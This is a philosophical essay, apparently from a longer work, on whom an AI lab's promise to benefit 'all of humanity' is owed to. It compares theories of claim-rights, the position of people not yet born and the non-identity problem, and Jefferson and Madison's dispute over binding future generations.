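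It should be easier to hold a claim than to have a duty, because a claim doesn't require its holder to do anything. Ben can have a claim against Ann while he is asleep, so humanity might have one even if eight billion people are never ready to act together. OpenAI has to act on humanity's claim, and it has a board and a chief executive. If Wringe is right that humankind needn't be an agent to have a duty, it seems that it needn't be one to have a claim either. The claim-holders could also include babies, whom Wringe's definition of the global collective leaves out because they aren't yet rational agents.

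However, the argument for humankind's duties doesn't fully carry over to claims. Wringe needs humankind to bear duties as a last resort because a duty can't exist unless someone has it. A duty owed to nobody in particular is much less puzzling, and Grotius thought that a firm declaration could create one. So if you can't find anyone who holds the claim against OpenAI, you can conclude that nobody does and still think OpenAI ought to keep its word. Wringe's replies remove one reason for denying that humankind holds a claim, but they don't show that it does.

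They also do little to persuade a will theorist, for whom having a claim means controlling the other party's duty. Adina Preda, who accepts this theory, concludes that only groups with collective decision procedures can have rights. The best reply is again that humankind could acquire such procedures, but being able to acquire control of a duty isn't the same as having it, and humankind can't organise itself quickly.

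### Who belongs, and who is left to make the promise

Sceptics about group rights also complain that most groups have no clear boundary. Ethnic and cultural groups shade into each other, and a law that gives a group rights may end up deciding who is in it. This is less of a problem for humankind than for most groups, because every living person belongs to it. List and Koenig-Archibugi discuss two ways of deciding who should take part in a decision, which are to include everyone it may affect or to include people who share an identity. They think the first gives good reason to consider all of humanity a candidate for self-government, at least on global issues. The boundary is even simpler to settle for a promise, because the promisor sets it by naming the group. OpenAI chose the words "all of humanity", so it can hardly object that they cover too many people, although they leave it unclear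 whether people not yet born are included.

Another objection is that if everyone is in the group, nobody is left outside to owe it anything. People who hold a right jointly can't hold it against one of themselves, because that person would then have a right against himself. If Altman had promised in his own name to benefit humanity, he would be one of the people holding the claim against him.

The promisor is OpenAI, which is a company, not a human being. French's own example is the Gulf Oil Corporation, which could be responsible for cleaning up pollution without that responsibility being divided among its employees. If the same is true of OpenAI, its duty isn't simply a duty of Altman and his colleagues, and humankind has an outsider to make a claim against. Someone who thinks a company is nothing more than its people can't use this reply, but they could say that a promise to everyone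 really means everyone else, which is how most people would understand it. The corporate conception has no difficulty here, because a football club can demand a subscription from its own members.

Wringe considers a related worry, that people identify with a group only by contrast with others. He accepts that this happens but sees no reason to think it always must.

### How humankind could act on a claim

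On the interest theory, a duty can give you a claim just by serving your interests, so humankind can hold a claim without being organised. Raz's account uses this theory and supports a joint claim, at least to AI that doesn't endanger everyone, if that claim can't be reduced to separate individual claims. But nobody could use the joint claim on humankind's behalf, either to demand that OpenAI keep its promise or to release it. French, List and Pettit, and Preda require more of a group, and any group that meets their requirements can also act. Humankind doesn't meet them, so on their accounts it holds no claim for now, and any claim there is belongs to individual people.

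Humankind might still become able to act as a group. List and Koenig-Archibugi count a population as a "demos", a people capable of governing itself, if some feasible change would turn it into a democratic, state-like agent. They think the population of the European Union has moved towards meeting this test, while Yugoslavia's population failed it during the country's breakup. They argue that a global demos is possible in principle, and Koenig-Archibugi's *The Universal Republic* examines whether a democratic world state is feasible and desirable.

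But if people did create a world parliament, the parliament might then hold the claim instead of humankind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people don't normally describe the rights of Parliament or Congress as group rights, because they seem to belong to an institution. Or a world parliament might be more like a guardian, acting on a claim that belongs to someone else. A treaty already creates this kind of arrangement for the deep seabed, vesting rights in mankind and setting up an authority to act on its behalf.

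A body like that for AI could demand, without raising many objections, that OpenAI keep its promise. Releasing the company would be a bigger step, because it would give up something that belongs to people who might have refused. List and Pettit think even a properly organised group should have only the rights that benefit individual people. If so, a world body might have standing to hold a lab to its mission but not to release it at the expense of the 100 million people who would lose.

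## What makes someone the holder of a claim: the will theory and the interest theory

If Ann promises Ben that she will drive his mother to hospital, his mother benefits, but only Ben can release Ann from the promise. In *Are there any natural rights?* (1955), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a very similar case, in which one man promises another to look after the other man's mother. Hart thought that only the son has a right here. The mother benefits from the duty, but the promisor owes it to her son, who can insist on it or release him.

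In 1955, Hart argued against the theory that you have a right whenever someone else's duty benefits you. Babies and animals benefit from other people's duties, but he didn't think at the time that they had rights. He compared a duty to a chain that binds one person, while the other end lies "in the hands of another to use if he chooses". On this view, which philosophers call the will theory, to hold a claim is to control someone else's duty.

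Sreenivasan (2005), in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights*, lists the three powers that Hart later counted as full control. The claim-holder can cancel the duty, decide whether to enforce it after a breach, and excuse the other party from paying compensation. Ben can tell Ann not to come. If the lift was part of a contract and she doesn't turn up, he can choose whether to sue her and can excuse her from paying the taxi fare. Someone with only one of these powers still has a claim but less control.

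The political philosopher Hillel Steiner developed the will theory in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), where he called all rights "essentially property rights". Even if you love looking at your neighbour's garden, she can pave it over because it's hers. In the same way, Ben's mother may need the lift more than he does, but the lift is his to give up. Steiner also concluded that people who don't exist yet have no rights, because they don't control anyone's duties.

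### Why humankind as one body would have no claim

If the will theory is right, humankind's claim fails in four steps:

1. To hold a claim against OpenAI, humankind must control some part of OpenAI's duty, for example by being able to cancel or enforce it.
2. Controlling a duty means choosing what happens to it.
3. Something can choose only if it has a mind, as Ben does, or a procedure for deciding, as a football club does.
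4. Humankind as one body has neither.

So humankind holds no claim, even if OpenAI announced in so many words that it was making humankind a promise.

The will theory has difficulty with the idea that someone could choose for humankind, as parents choose for a baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, the will theorist has to explain why a parent who controls the duty to feed a baby is exercising the baby's control and not her own. The theorist can't answer that the claim is the baby's, since control was supposed to explain whose claim it is. If a United Nations agency could hold OpenAI to its mission, the theorist would likewise have to explain why the claim was humankind's and not the agency's. Rob Bonta can already enforce the memorandum, so on this theory his office holds a claim under it, and the people of California are only beneficiaries.

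Individuals qualify more easily as claim holders under the will theory. If the lab made its promise to each person, each adult can release the lab from what it owes her, so each adult holds a claim. Babies and people in comas can't release the lab, so they hold no claim. If Ben fell into a coma on Monday, he would lose his claim, and Ann would not owe anyone the lift.

A will theorist can allow for a claim that its holder can't cancel, provided she keeps some other control over it. Sreenivasan mentions French law, under which artists can't waive the duty not to distort their work but can sue anyone who breaches it. Bernard Buffet painted a single composition on six panels of a refrigerator, and when its owner put one panel up for sale on its own, Buffet sued and won. But humankind can't choose to sue either, so it couldn't have even this sort of claim.

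### Protections nobody can sign away

Suppose a roofer could legally sign away her right to a safety harness. Her employer might offer £20 a week to anyone who signed, or quietly hire only people who did. A law that doesn't let her sign protects her better. The Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick observed that people typically think such a restriction makes a right stronger. On the will theory, taking away some of her control weakens her right, and taking away all of it abolishes the right. The right not to be enslaved, which nobody can waive, is an extreme example of a right restricted in this way.

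Nigel Simmonds, who defends the will theory, replied that someone who can't waive a duty may still be able to sue over it, so she still has a claim. Where people have no control over the duty at all, as with the criminal law against murder, he accepted that the law gives them no right, but he thought they could waive the duty morally. Sreenivasan rejects both replies. On the will theory, the roofer's claim is still weaker than it was before, which is the opposite of what most people believe. And even if Simmonds is right that people can consent to being killed, someone who says "you have a right to life that you can't waive" would be mistaken but not contradicting herself, as the will theory implies she is.

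The interest theory avoids these problems because it says someone holds a claim if the duty serves her interests in the right way, and the roofer, the baby and the comatose Ben all have interests. Raz also requires the interest to be strong enough to justify the duty, but Matthew Kramer doesn't. *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?* reports that Kramer requires the duty to protect something typically good for a being of the holder's kind, and the holder can be a group or a person. His version suits promises better, since OpenAI may have its duty because of what it said, whether or not Clara's interests alone would have justified it.

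Clara's interest alone was too weak to justify the lab's safety tests when her risk was tiny, but Raz thinks other people's interests can help justify some claims. The public's interest helps justify the journalist's claim, because protecting her is how the public gets its news. Sreenivasan objects that this treats her as a tool for serving everyone else. Even if his objection fails, Ben's interest can't help justify Clara's claim in this way, because the tests don't protect him by protecting her.

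Interest theorists also have to avoid counting too many people as claim holders. If you promise your brother to pay your sister £100, and she would spend it on a present for her child, the child benefits from your promise, but hardly anyone would say that you owe the child anything. Kramer's test is whether showing that someone lost out is enough to show that you broke the duty. Showing that your sister didn't get the £100 is enough, but showing that her child didn't get the present isn't, because your sister might have spent the money on something else.

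The test gives sensible answers for the 100 million people who lose money under the lab's policy. If the lab promised that everyone would gain, one person's loss is enough to establish a breach, so that person has a claim. If it promised only that the total would rise, one person's loss doesn't establish a breach, and any claim would have to belong to humankind as a whole.

However, Sreenivasan points out that a loss is never enough to show a breach, because somebody might have released the promisor first. If Ben cancels the lift, his mother's missed appointment isn't Ann's fault. Kramer sometimes says "unexcused detriment" instead, but you can't tell whether a loss is unexcused without knowing whether there was a breach. This is a serious problem for a promise to humanity, because you need to know who could release the lab before you can use the test to find out who holds a claim against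 it.

### A claim without the power to release

On the interest theory, unlike the will theory, you can hold a claim without controlling the duty. Your interests can give you the claim, but a power to release the other party needs its own justification. Usually there is one. Ben is better off being able to cancel the lift, because he knows whether his sister is free to drive instead. The roofer is better off without the power to waive her claim to a harness, so an interest theorist can say that she has the claim but not the power. Nobody else needs to have the power either, so a lab could owe humanity a real duty under its promise even if nobody could release it.

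This shows only that such a promise is possible. Whether the labs' promises are like this depends partly on whether Clara would be better off with the power to release. Suppose a lab adds a line to its chatbot's terms of service saying "You release us from any promise to benefit you." Hundreds of millions of people might click "accept" without reading it, and each would have given up a claim and received nothing in return. The power to release is also worth little to any one person, because the lab would still owe the same thing to everyone else. That makes Clara's position rather like the roofer's. But someone who thinks nobody should build AGI may sincerely not want the company to owe him anything, and it seems high-handed to deny him that choice. An interest theorist could take a middle position and treat a release as valid only if it is deliberate, which would exclude clicking "accept"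 without reading.

### Claims that depend on matching control

On Sreenivasan's hybrid of the two theories, you hold a claim if the control you have over a duty matches, by design, the control that is best for you. Ben has a claim because he can release Ann and is better off with that power. The roofer has one because she can't release her employer and is better off without that power. Ben's mother has no claim. She has no control over Ann's duty, but that's because Ann didn't make the promise to her, not because she is better off without control.

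Sreenivasan also allows for surrogates. If a guardian can waive a duty for a child's benefit, the claim is the child's. In a footnote, he suggests extending this to cases where it is best for the claim-holder that nobody can waive the duty. This would be one way for humanity to have a claim that no one could waive.

Whether the hybrid theory gives humankind as one body a claim depends on why humankind can't release OpenAI. If OpenAI made its promise to humankind, the reason is that humankind can't make decisions. Ben can't either while he is in a coma, and the theory lets comatose people keep their claims. If humankind is only the beneficiary, it is in the mother's position and has no claim. To hold a claim, humankind also needs interests of its own, which people who think that only individual lives matter will deny it has.

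Individuals raise a different problem for the hybrid theory. In its final version, a promisee who can release the promisor, but would be better off without that power, has no claim. Sreenivasan calls this a mild complication, since he thinks any plausible theory of promising gives promisees the power for their own good. That is clearly right about Ben and the lift, but less clear for billions of people who can sign a release by accepting terms of service. If they had this power and it mostly hurt them, the theory would deny that they had a claim, which seems harsh when their only problem is that they are easy to exploit.

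The theory is more helpful on the role of officials. Public prosecutors control the criminal law's duties, and Sreenivasan thinks that whether you hold a claim under the criminal law depends on why they have this control. You hold a claim if the reason is that their control best protects individuals, but not if it is to keep the administration of justice consistent. If both reasons apply, he asks which would win if they conflicted. The same questions apply to attorneys general, who enforce charities' duties when the people a charity serves can't sue. Those people hold the claims if the law gives attorneys general this job because it's the best way to look after them, but not if the reason is to spare charities from constant lawsuits.

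### Claims that come with a role

The philosopher Leif Wenar ties claims to roles and kinds, such as journalist, parent or human being. Schaab (2017), in *Why it is Disrespectful to Violate Rights*, quotes his three conditions for holding a claim. A norm must give people in one role a duty to do something to or for people in another, the people in the second role must want such duties fulfilled, and enforcing the duties must be appropriate. To "want" something here is to have a reason, given by one's role, to want it. A promisee has a reason to want the promise kept, even if she has forgotten about it.

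The first condition excludes some people who might seem to have a claim. Wardens want prisoners to stay in prison, but they have no right to it, because the law doesn't describe the prisoners' duty as a duty to wardens. A duty to benefit human beings does mention Clara, and as a human being she also has reasons to want AGI to go well. But it may not be appropriate to enforce the whole duty. An attorney general can sensibly make OpenAI publish its Charter, as the memorandum requires, but it's hard to see how anyone could force a company to ensure that AGI benefits everybody. So Wenar's theory probably gives Clara a claim to the more specific parts of the mission.

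The theory also makes it easier for humankind as one body to hold a claim. Wanting something in Wenar's sense isn't a state of mind, so humankind could meet the second condition without having a mind, as long as it can fill the role of promisee. But Wenar sets out to explain which statements about rights make sense to ordinary speakers, not which are true, so his theory shows at most that "OpenAI owes it to humanity" makes sense. It also doesn't settle who could release the lab, because it allows rights that nobody can waive.

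### The promisee's authority

Whatever their view of rights in general, some philosophers think that the promisee alone has authority over the promised matter. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, traces this view from Grotius and Kant to Hart and David Owens. Owens thinks that if Ann promises you a lift, you can demand it "for any reason, good or bad". People have an interest in having this authority, separate from their interest in getting a lift. If the lift becomes unfairly expensive for Ann, you may have a strong reason to release her, but she still owes you the lift until you do.

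If a lab made its promise to humankind, no board, court or attorney general could release it, however good their reasons. They could only decide not to enforce the promise. Since humankind can't release the lab either, the lab would have to keep its promise indefinitely. But Owens's view is a reason to doubt that the lab made a promise at all. If the point of promising is to give somebody authority, there is little point in promising something to a body that can't use that authority. His view fits much better with a promise to each person.

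Molina thinks that either party can end some duties. Someone who joins a political party owes it some loyalty and mustn't plot with its opponents, but she can end that duty by resigning. Molina calls these duties "commitments" and thinks that sexual fidelity is often one of them. OpenAI's lawyers might like this idea, since the Charter uses the word "commit". On this reading, OpenAI could end its duty to humanity to pursue its mission by announcing that it was ending it.

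But the lab's choice of word doesn't settle which kind of duty it has. Molina argues that party members can release themselves from loyalty, and not only be released by the party, because the value of that loyalty depends on their being free to leave. The public gains nothing from a lab's freedom to drop its mission, and the lab is most likely to want to do so when the mission gets expensive. Molina also accepts that some duties, such as the duty not to injure people, would fail in their purpose if the people who had them could release themselves. A duty to avoid an AI catastrophe looks like one of these. Even with a real commitment, someone who releases herself for no good reason can wrong the person she made it to, who may demand an explanation.

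### Wronging people outside the promise

Conventionalists, such as David Hume and John Rawls, think that promises work only because people maintain a useful practice of making and keeping them. Hume imagined two farmers whose crops ripen a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but if neither trusts the other to return the favour, both lose their harvest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, Rawls held that you must follow the rules of a just institution if you have voluntarily accepted its benefits. On his account, someone who breaks a promise takes advantage of everybody who keeps theirs.

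This would include Clara, who keeps her promises to her neighbours and has never heard of OpenAI. If OpenAI attracted staff and donations because people believed its declarations, and then broke them, it would be free-riding on a practice that she helps to maintain. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy denies that breaking a promise primarily wrongs the promisee. Most people would disagree, since when Ann breaks a promise to Ben, she apologises to him and not to everyone who keeps promises. Clara would also have the same kind of complaint against Ann as she has against OpenAI.

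People outside a promise have no say in whether the promisor is released. If Ben releases Ann from her promise, she can stay at home without breaking the rules of promising, so nobody has a complaint. There may be no rule about who can release someone from a promise to humankind, because such promises are so rare. A conventionalist could say that nobody can release the lab now, but that people could come to accept a rule that lets somebody do so.

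Some philosophers doubt that the will and interest theories compete. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, cites Siegfried Van Duffel's view that they describe two kinds of right, one a matter of control and the other of protection. If so, humankind could have a claim of the second kind without one of the first.

The table assumes that the lab's words create a duty, and that every living person who can understand the promise has heard it.

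| Theory | Does humankind as one body hold a claim? | Does each living person? | Who can release the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will theory | No, because it can't decide anything | Each promisee who can make decisions, so not babies | Each holder, for her own claim only |
| Interest theory | Yes, if humankind has interests of its own or people hold one claim jointly | Yes, if the duty protects each person's interests in the right way | The theory leaves this open, and it may be nobody |
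| Hybrid theory | Yes, if the lab made the promise to it and it has interests of its own | Yes, if her control over the duty is what is best for her | Each person, if she is better off with the power; otherwise a surrogate or nobody |
| Role-based theory | Yes, if it can be a promisee | Yes, for the parts of the duty that it is appropriate to enforce | The theory leaves this open |
| Promisee's sole authority | Only if it can be a promisee | Yes, if the lab made the promise to each person | Only the promisee, so nobody if that is humankind |
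| Conventionalism | Only if the practice has a rule that gives it one | Yes, if she is a promisee; breach may also wrong everyone else who keeps promises | Whoever the rules name, which is normally the promisee |

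## People not yet born as promisees

Clara, the farmer who has never heard of OpenAI, was alive when the company published its Charter in 2018, but Dana won't be born until 2160. If "all of humanity" includes everyone who will ever live, OpenAI has made a promise to Dana, or at least about her. Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" seems to be largely about people like her. But it is hard to see how a company can owe anything to a person who doesn't exist.

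### Whether Dana can have a claim

The philosopher Richard De George thought that future generations can't be "the present bearer or subject of anything, including rights", because they don't exist now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* quotes him and cites Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek for the same view. On this view, a promise to someone not yet born creates no more obligation than a promise to Sherlock Holmes.

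Steiner argues from the will theory that people who don't exist yet control nobody's duties. His argument is weaker when the promisor is a company, because a person who made the promise would be dead before Dana could demand anything. If OpenAI still exists in 2178, Dana could insist that it keep its promise or release it from the promise, just as Ben can with Ann. So a will theorist could allow her a claim once she is old enough to decide.

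The usual reply to De George is that Dana, unlike Holmes, will exist. She will have rights then, and what people do today can violate them. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. He could hardly excuse himself by saying that the child hadn't been born when he left the glass. Gosseries (2008), in *On Future Generations’ Future Rights*, also places the rights in the future, though the matching duties can bind people now. In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, Gosseries (2008) accepts that such rights are difficult to write into law but thinks the difficulties "not insurmountable".

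Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, went further and argued that future people already have rights. In his view, anything that has interests, or can have them, can have rights. The Taj Mahal can't have rights, because nobody can look after it for its own sake. He modeled future people's rights on an unborn child's right to property, which protects interests the child will have later. That right is contingent on birth and lapses if the child dies first. Feinberg thought that future generations have contingent rights too, even though we don't know who they will be. He compared harming them to throwing a bomb at people in the distance, which is wrong even if we can't make out their faces.

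These replies work best for rights that don't come from promises. Dana will need clean water whatever anyone says today, so a factory can't escape its duty not to poison her by making an announcement. But a promissory claim depends on the promise still being in force. Suppose OpenAI declares in 2040 that it is dropping its mission. Living promisees can object that a promisor can't release itself. Dana can't object yet, and by the time she can, there may be no promise left to give her a claim.

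To be safe from this, Dana needs an immunity in 2040, 120 years before her birth. Feinberg's account can give her one, because she would already have a right that OpenAI's announcement would violate. If her rights begin only at birth, it is less clear what stops the company from changing its mind, except that it also made the promise to people who were alive.

### A lab that races

Suppose a lab finishes an AGI model in 2030. It can race by releasing the model at once, or wait three years to complete its safety tests. If it races, people will be slightly richer until about 2080, but then AI accidents will make life much harder for several centuries, though still well worth living. It seems obvious that the lab would wrong Dana by racing.

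But racing also changes who is born. Parfit claims that if your parents hadn't conceived you within a month of when they did, you would never have existed, because a different egg or sperm would have produced a different child. So anything that alters when people meet, move house or decide to have children also changes which children are born. The European Commission found that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies, most of whom would very probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. AGI would disrupt far more lives than a student exchange. Parfit asks how many of us would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars, and he thinks that one or two centuries after a large change of policy, a community may contain nobody who would have been born either way.

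So if the lab had waited, Dana would almost certainly not exist, and other people would be enjoying the better lives in 2160. Her life is worth living, so it isn't worse for her than never existing. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. People already alive in 2030 could still have a complaint, because they exist whatever the lab does, and so, probably, does a baby conceived the day before the decision. But the share of people who owe their existence to the lab's choice grows every year.

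A few philosophers accept that such choices wrong nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, David Boonin thinks the contrary intuition comes from confusing these unusual cases with ordinary ones, in which people who are badly off are usually worse off than they would otherwise have been. Parfit did not draw this conclusion. The philosopher Lawlor points out that Parfit kept his judgement of the cases and looked for a better explanation of it, though writers on practical questions often cite the problem as if it were a decisive reason to permit something.

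Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. That gives the lab a reason to wait, but it doesn't give Dana a complaint, because it is about which outcome is better, not what anyone owes her. If this were the only objection to racing, the lab would have acted badly without wronging Dana, and she would have nothing to release it from.

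### Breaking a promise without harming anyone

A promise seems to offer Dana a way around the problem, because breaking a promise can wrong someone without harming them. Suppose Ann promises to sell Ben her car on Friday but sells it to a colleague on Thursday, and the engine fails a week later. Ben is better off than if Ann had kept her word, but she still owed him the car and owes him an apology. James Woodward and several other philosophers similarly argue that a child may have a right to be born into minimally decent conditions, so parents who ignore that right can wrong the child without harming it.

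Parfit objected to this appeal to rights. If the lab had to violate Dana's right for her to exist, and she is glad to exist, she would presumably waive the right. But someone who would waive a right hasn't necessarily waived it, which is why Ben's brother couldn't release Ann on his own initiative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that a person can have a legitimate complaint about how she came into existence without wishing that it hadn't happened. Dana also might not waive her right, since keeping it can't undo her birth in 2160 and might get her some compensation.

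It is harder to say whether the lab could ever have kept its promise to someone not yet born. Parfit describes a girl who has a child at 14 and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. Suppose she had promised her future first child that she would finish school before having him. Her son might complain, "You promised me you'd wait." She could reply that if she had waited, she would have kept the promise to that other child, not to him.

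A promise can be made to a particular person or to whoever fits a description. Nobody in 2018 could promise anything to Dana in particular if she wasn't born yet, because nobody could pick her out. But a university can promise a scholarship to whoever comes top in mathematics each year, and the winner in 2060 will have a claim even if she wasn't born when the university made the promise. A promise to all of humanity, if it covers future people at all, has to cover them as people who fit a description.

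Rahul Kumar, who works within T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, defends a general version of this idea. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Kumar argues that what you owe someone depends on what type of person they are, such as an employee or a future person, not on which individual they are. An employer can owe safe machinery to whoever turns up for work on Monday. If the lab, by racing, breaches what it owes to future people as a type, it wrongs Dana because she is one of them.

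Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that this works for employees but not for Dana. An employee has her own reasons to want safe machinery. Future people in general may have a reason to object to racing, but Dana herself doesn't, because she wouldn't exist without it, and Martin thinks the reasons that matter morally are those of actual people. Katz reports that Kumar's allies say contractualism both "gets around" the problem, by leaving particular identities out of the decision, and "solves" it, by showing that a particular person is wronged. Dana would have a claim only if contractualism solves the problem in this second sense.

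A promise strengthens Kumar's position a little. Ben has a reason to complain about the car however well off he is, because Ann gave him her word. Dana may have the same reason. But Ann could have kept her promise to Ben, while nothing the lab could have done in 2030 would have kept a promise to Dana to wait. So a promise lets Dana answer the objection that she wasn't harmed, but perhaps not the objection that no one could have done for her what she says they owed her.

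This difficulty affects only what the lab does before Dana's conception. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who, for $50,000, agree to conceive a child and give it to a rich man as a slave. If they had earlier promised freedom to any child they might have, they could still keep that promise after the birth by refusing to hand the child over. Likewise, a lab that raced in 2030 could still protect Dana from accidents in 2180 or give her a share of its profits. If it doesn't, she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. So a promise to share the benefits of AGI with whoever is alive is much easier to defend than a promise to future people not to race.

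### What counts as benefiting Dana

OpenAI promised that AGI would benefit people, and "benefit" normally involves a comparison. Dana's life after AGI can't be compared with her life before it, because she wasn't alive then. Another comparison is with a world without AGI, where she would very probably never have existed. Parfit thinks one can reasonably say either that causing a person to exist can benefit them or that it can't. If it can, the lab benefits Dana just by causing the events that lead to her birth, however badly it behaves, as long as her life is worth living. If it can't, developing AGI can't benefit her, and the lab can benefit her only through what it does once she exists.

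Neither result is a plausible reading of the mission. One alternative is to drop the comparison and ask whether Dana falls below some decent level of well-being. On this "threshold" view of harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends for future people, she can be worse off than she ought to be even if she is no worse off than she would have been otherwise. A common objection is that the threshold misses harms to people who are well off. Someone who steals a rich man's convertible harms him, though he remains far above any plausible threshold. Similarly, a lab that promised Dana great benefits and left her with only a decent life would seem to have broken its promise.

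A promise can solve this by specifying what each person is owed. If a lab promised everyone alive in any year an equal share of a tenth of its profits, we could easily tell whether Dana had received her share, without asking who she would otherwise have been. The labs' mission statements specify no such amount, so Dana's claim under them is vaguer than Clara's.

### Infants and unborn grandchildren

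On the stricter views of uptake, even a well-defined promise has to reach somebody, and Dana, who isn't born yet, can't hear it or accept it. Babies can't either, but people still promise them things. If a father promises his newborn daughter that he will pay for her studies, her mother can accept for her. Feinberg thought that people who speak for infants are more than caretakers and represent the child's emerging interests, and he said the same of those who speak for remote descendants. But the law determines who a baby's guardians are, and nobody has that position for Dana. Gosseries proposes a representative for future generations with a defined mandate, and a legislature could perhaps give such an official the power to accept promises.

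A gift in trust is a neater solution to the problem that unborn people can't accept a promise. Suppose a grandfather puts £300,000 in trust for all his grandchildren, two of whom have been born. The trustee takes the money and accepts the duty to look after it, and a third grandchild, born ten years later, gets a share without having accepted anything. The grandfather normally can't take the money back unless he kept the power to do so. If he had instead announced that he would give £100,000 to every grandchild he ever had, he would still have the money, and under Grotius's rule he could withdraw the offer from any grandchild for whom nobody had accepted it. The labs' mission statements are more like the announcement, while OpenAI's 2015 clause dedicating its property "irrevocably" to charitable purposes is more like the trust.

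The law also limits how far ahead private gifts of this kind can reach. Feinberg quotes the jurist John Salmond, who wrote that people could no longer leave a fortune to accumulate for a hundred years before it was distributed among their descendants. The trust is a good model for a grandchild born in ten years but a worse one for Dana, who is more than a century away.

### When Dana's claim would begin

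The table assumes that the lab's promise covers whoever exists later and that the lab still exists in Dana's lifetime.

| View | When does Dana's claim begin? | Can the lab wrong her before her birth? |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who exist can have claims, even in prospect | At birth, at the earliest | No |
| Will theory | When she can decide whether to hold the lab to its duty | No, since nobody yet controls a duty to her |
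| Future rights | At birth | Yes, if the effects reach her during her life |
| Feinberg's contingent rights | Now, on condition that she is born | Yes |
| A promisee must accept (Grotius, Thomson) | When she accepts, or when someone with the authority accepts for her | No, unless someone has already accepted for her |
| A promisee need only have a chance to reject (Shiffrin) | When she has that chance, and perhaps only once she understands the promise | Probably not |
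| Kumar's types of person | At birth, though the lab has duties to her type already | Yes |

Several of these views awkwardly imply that an AI lab that caused human extinction would not wrong the people who would otherwise have been born. Feinberg imagined everyone alive agreeing never to have children again. He thought the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights, since the future people in question would never exist. If a lab's AI killed everyone in 2040, it would wrong the billions of people it killed, but on Feinberg's view it would not wrong Dana, who would never be born. Frick (2020) likewise holds that our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on their existing, much as we have reason to keep the promises we make but no reason to make extra promises just so that we can keep them.

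So a lab might wrong all the people of 2160 by leaving them miserable, but would wrong none of them by preventing them from existing. Anyone who thinks extinction would be the gravest breach of a promise about humanity's long-term future, and not only because of the people it killed, needs another account of whom it wrongs. The obvious candidate is humankind as one body, which would lose its whole future.

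## Whether living people can waive what is owed to the unborn

Suppose that Dana, who will be born in 2160, holds a claim under a lab's promise. In 2030 the lab wants to be released from its duty, and nobody can ask her. Even if every adult alive signed a release, it isn't obvious that they could waive her claim.

Ben's brother couldn't release Ann from her promise to Ben without Ben's authorisation, and Dana, who hasn't been born, hasn't authorised anyone to release the lab. A child doesn't choose its guardian either, but the law makes the guardian responsible for looking after the child, and the child may be able to hold the guardian to account as an adult. Dana won't be able to sue the people who sign a release in 2030 or vote them out of office, because they will no longer be around. Living people also have a conflict of interest, because they would receive whatever the lab pays for its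 release.

On the other hand, every generation makes decisions for later ones. People alive today choose where to bury nuclear waste and how much Dana's government will owe, and if they may do that, it seems odd that they can't decide whether a company must keep its mission. If nobody can release the lab, the few people who drafted documents in 2015 and 2018 have decided for everyone after them, and their wording might turn out to be bad for Dana.

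But most of these decisions leave later people some room to change course. If a parliament passes a foolish law today, Dana's parliament can repeal it. If living people could release the lab on her behalf, she couldn't bring the duty back by voting, and would have to hope the lab promised again.

### Jefferson and Madison

*Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789) makes the best-known argument that the living are in charge. Jefferson thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, who may use it and take its produce without owning it outright, and that the dead have no power over it. He imagined a generation whose members all come of age on the same day and all die on another day 34 years later. They could take on debts that they would repay within those 34 years, but if they borrowed for longer, the land would belong to the dead and not to the next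 generation.

Generations overlap, so Jefferson used a French table of deaths to calculate how long a majority of the adults alive at any moment would survive. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should lapse after that time. He also thought the living could redirect gifts that churches, hospitals and colleges had received "in perpetuity" from earlier generations.

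A lab could use this argument. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, so by Jefferson's arithmetic the people alive in 2037 could treat it as expired. But the same letter is a problem for anyone who wants to sell a release. Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa so that they could "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest for 19 years and 12.5% a year forever after. He thought later French people would owe the lenders nothing, since not even the whole nation assembled could bind them. A lab that pays living people to give up Dana's claim is offering them much the same deal, since they spend the money and she bears the loss. Monticello's *Generational Debt* likewise reads Jefferson as giving the living a right only to what they can fairly use in their own lifetimes.

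A lab might reply that Dana's claim exists only because some people made a promise in 2018, unlike the soil of France, which each generation receives from nature, and that on Jefferson's view what those people set up lapses. This reply doesn't depend on a waiver, because it implies that by 2160 Dana has no claim for anyone to give up.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison replied that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. If they use improvements made by the dead, they also take on the obligations attached to those improvements. He added that some debts, such as the cost of fighting off an invasion, benefit people not yet born, so it can be fair to leave them part of the bill, as long as they aren't charged more than they receive. This would allow living people to change what Dana is owed if the change left her no worse off, but not to sell it and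 keep the money.

Madison also thought that people born into a society tacitly accept its laws if they don't object, since otherwise every new adult would have to agree expressly even to majority rule. One might likewise say that Dana accepts the release if she grows up and doesn't object, but her silence would be weak evidence of consent, because by then the lab would have been free for well over a century and objecting would achieve nothing.

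### Unborn beneficiaries can block the end of a trust

English trust law has had to settle this question because people often leave money to grandchildren who don't exist yet. In *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), a will directed that the income from some shares should accumulate until the beneficiary turned 25. At 21 he asked for the property, and the court let him have it. Lawyers now take the case to stand for a wider rule that adult beneficiaries of sound mind who are together entitled to everything can end a trust if they all agree, even against the wishes of the person who set it up.

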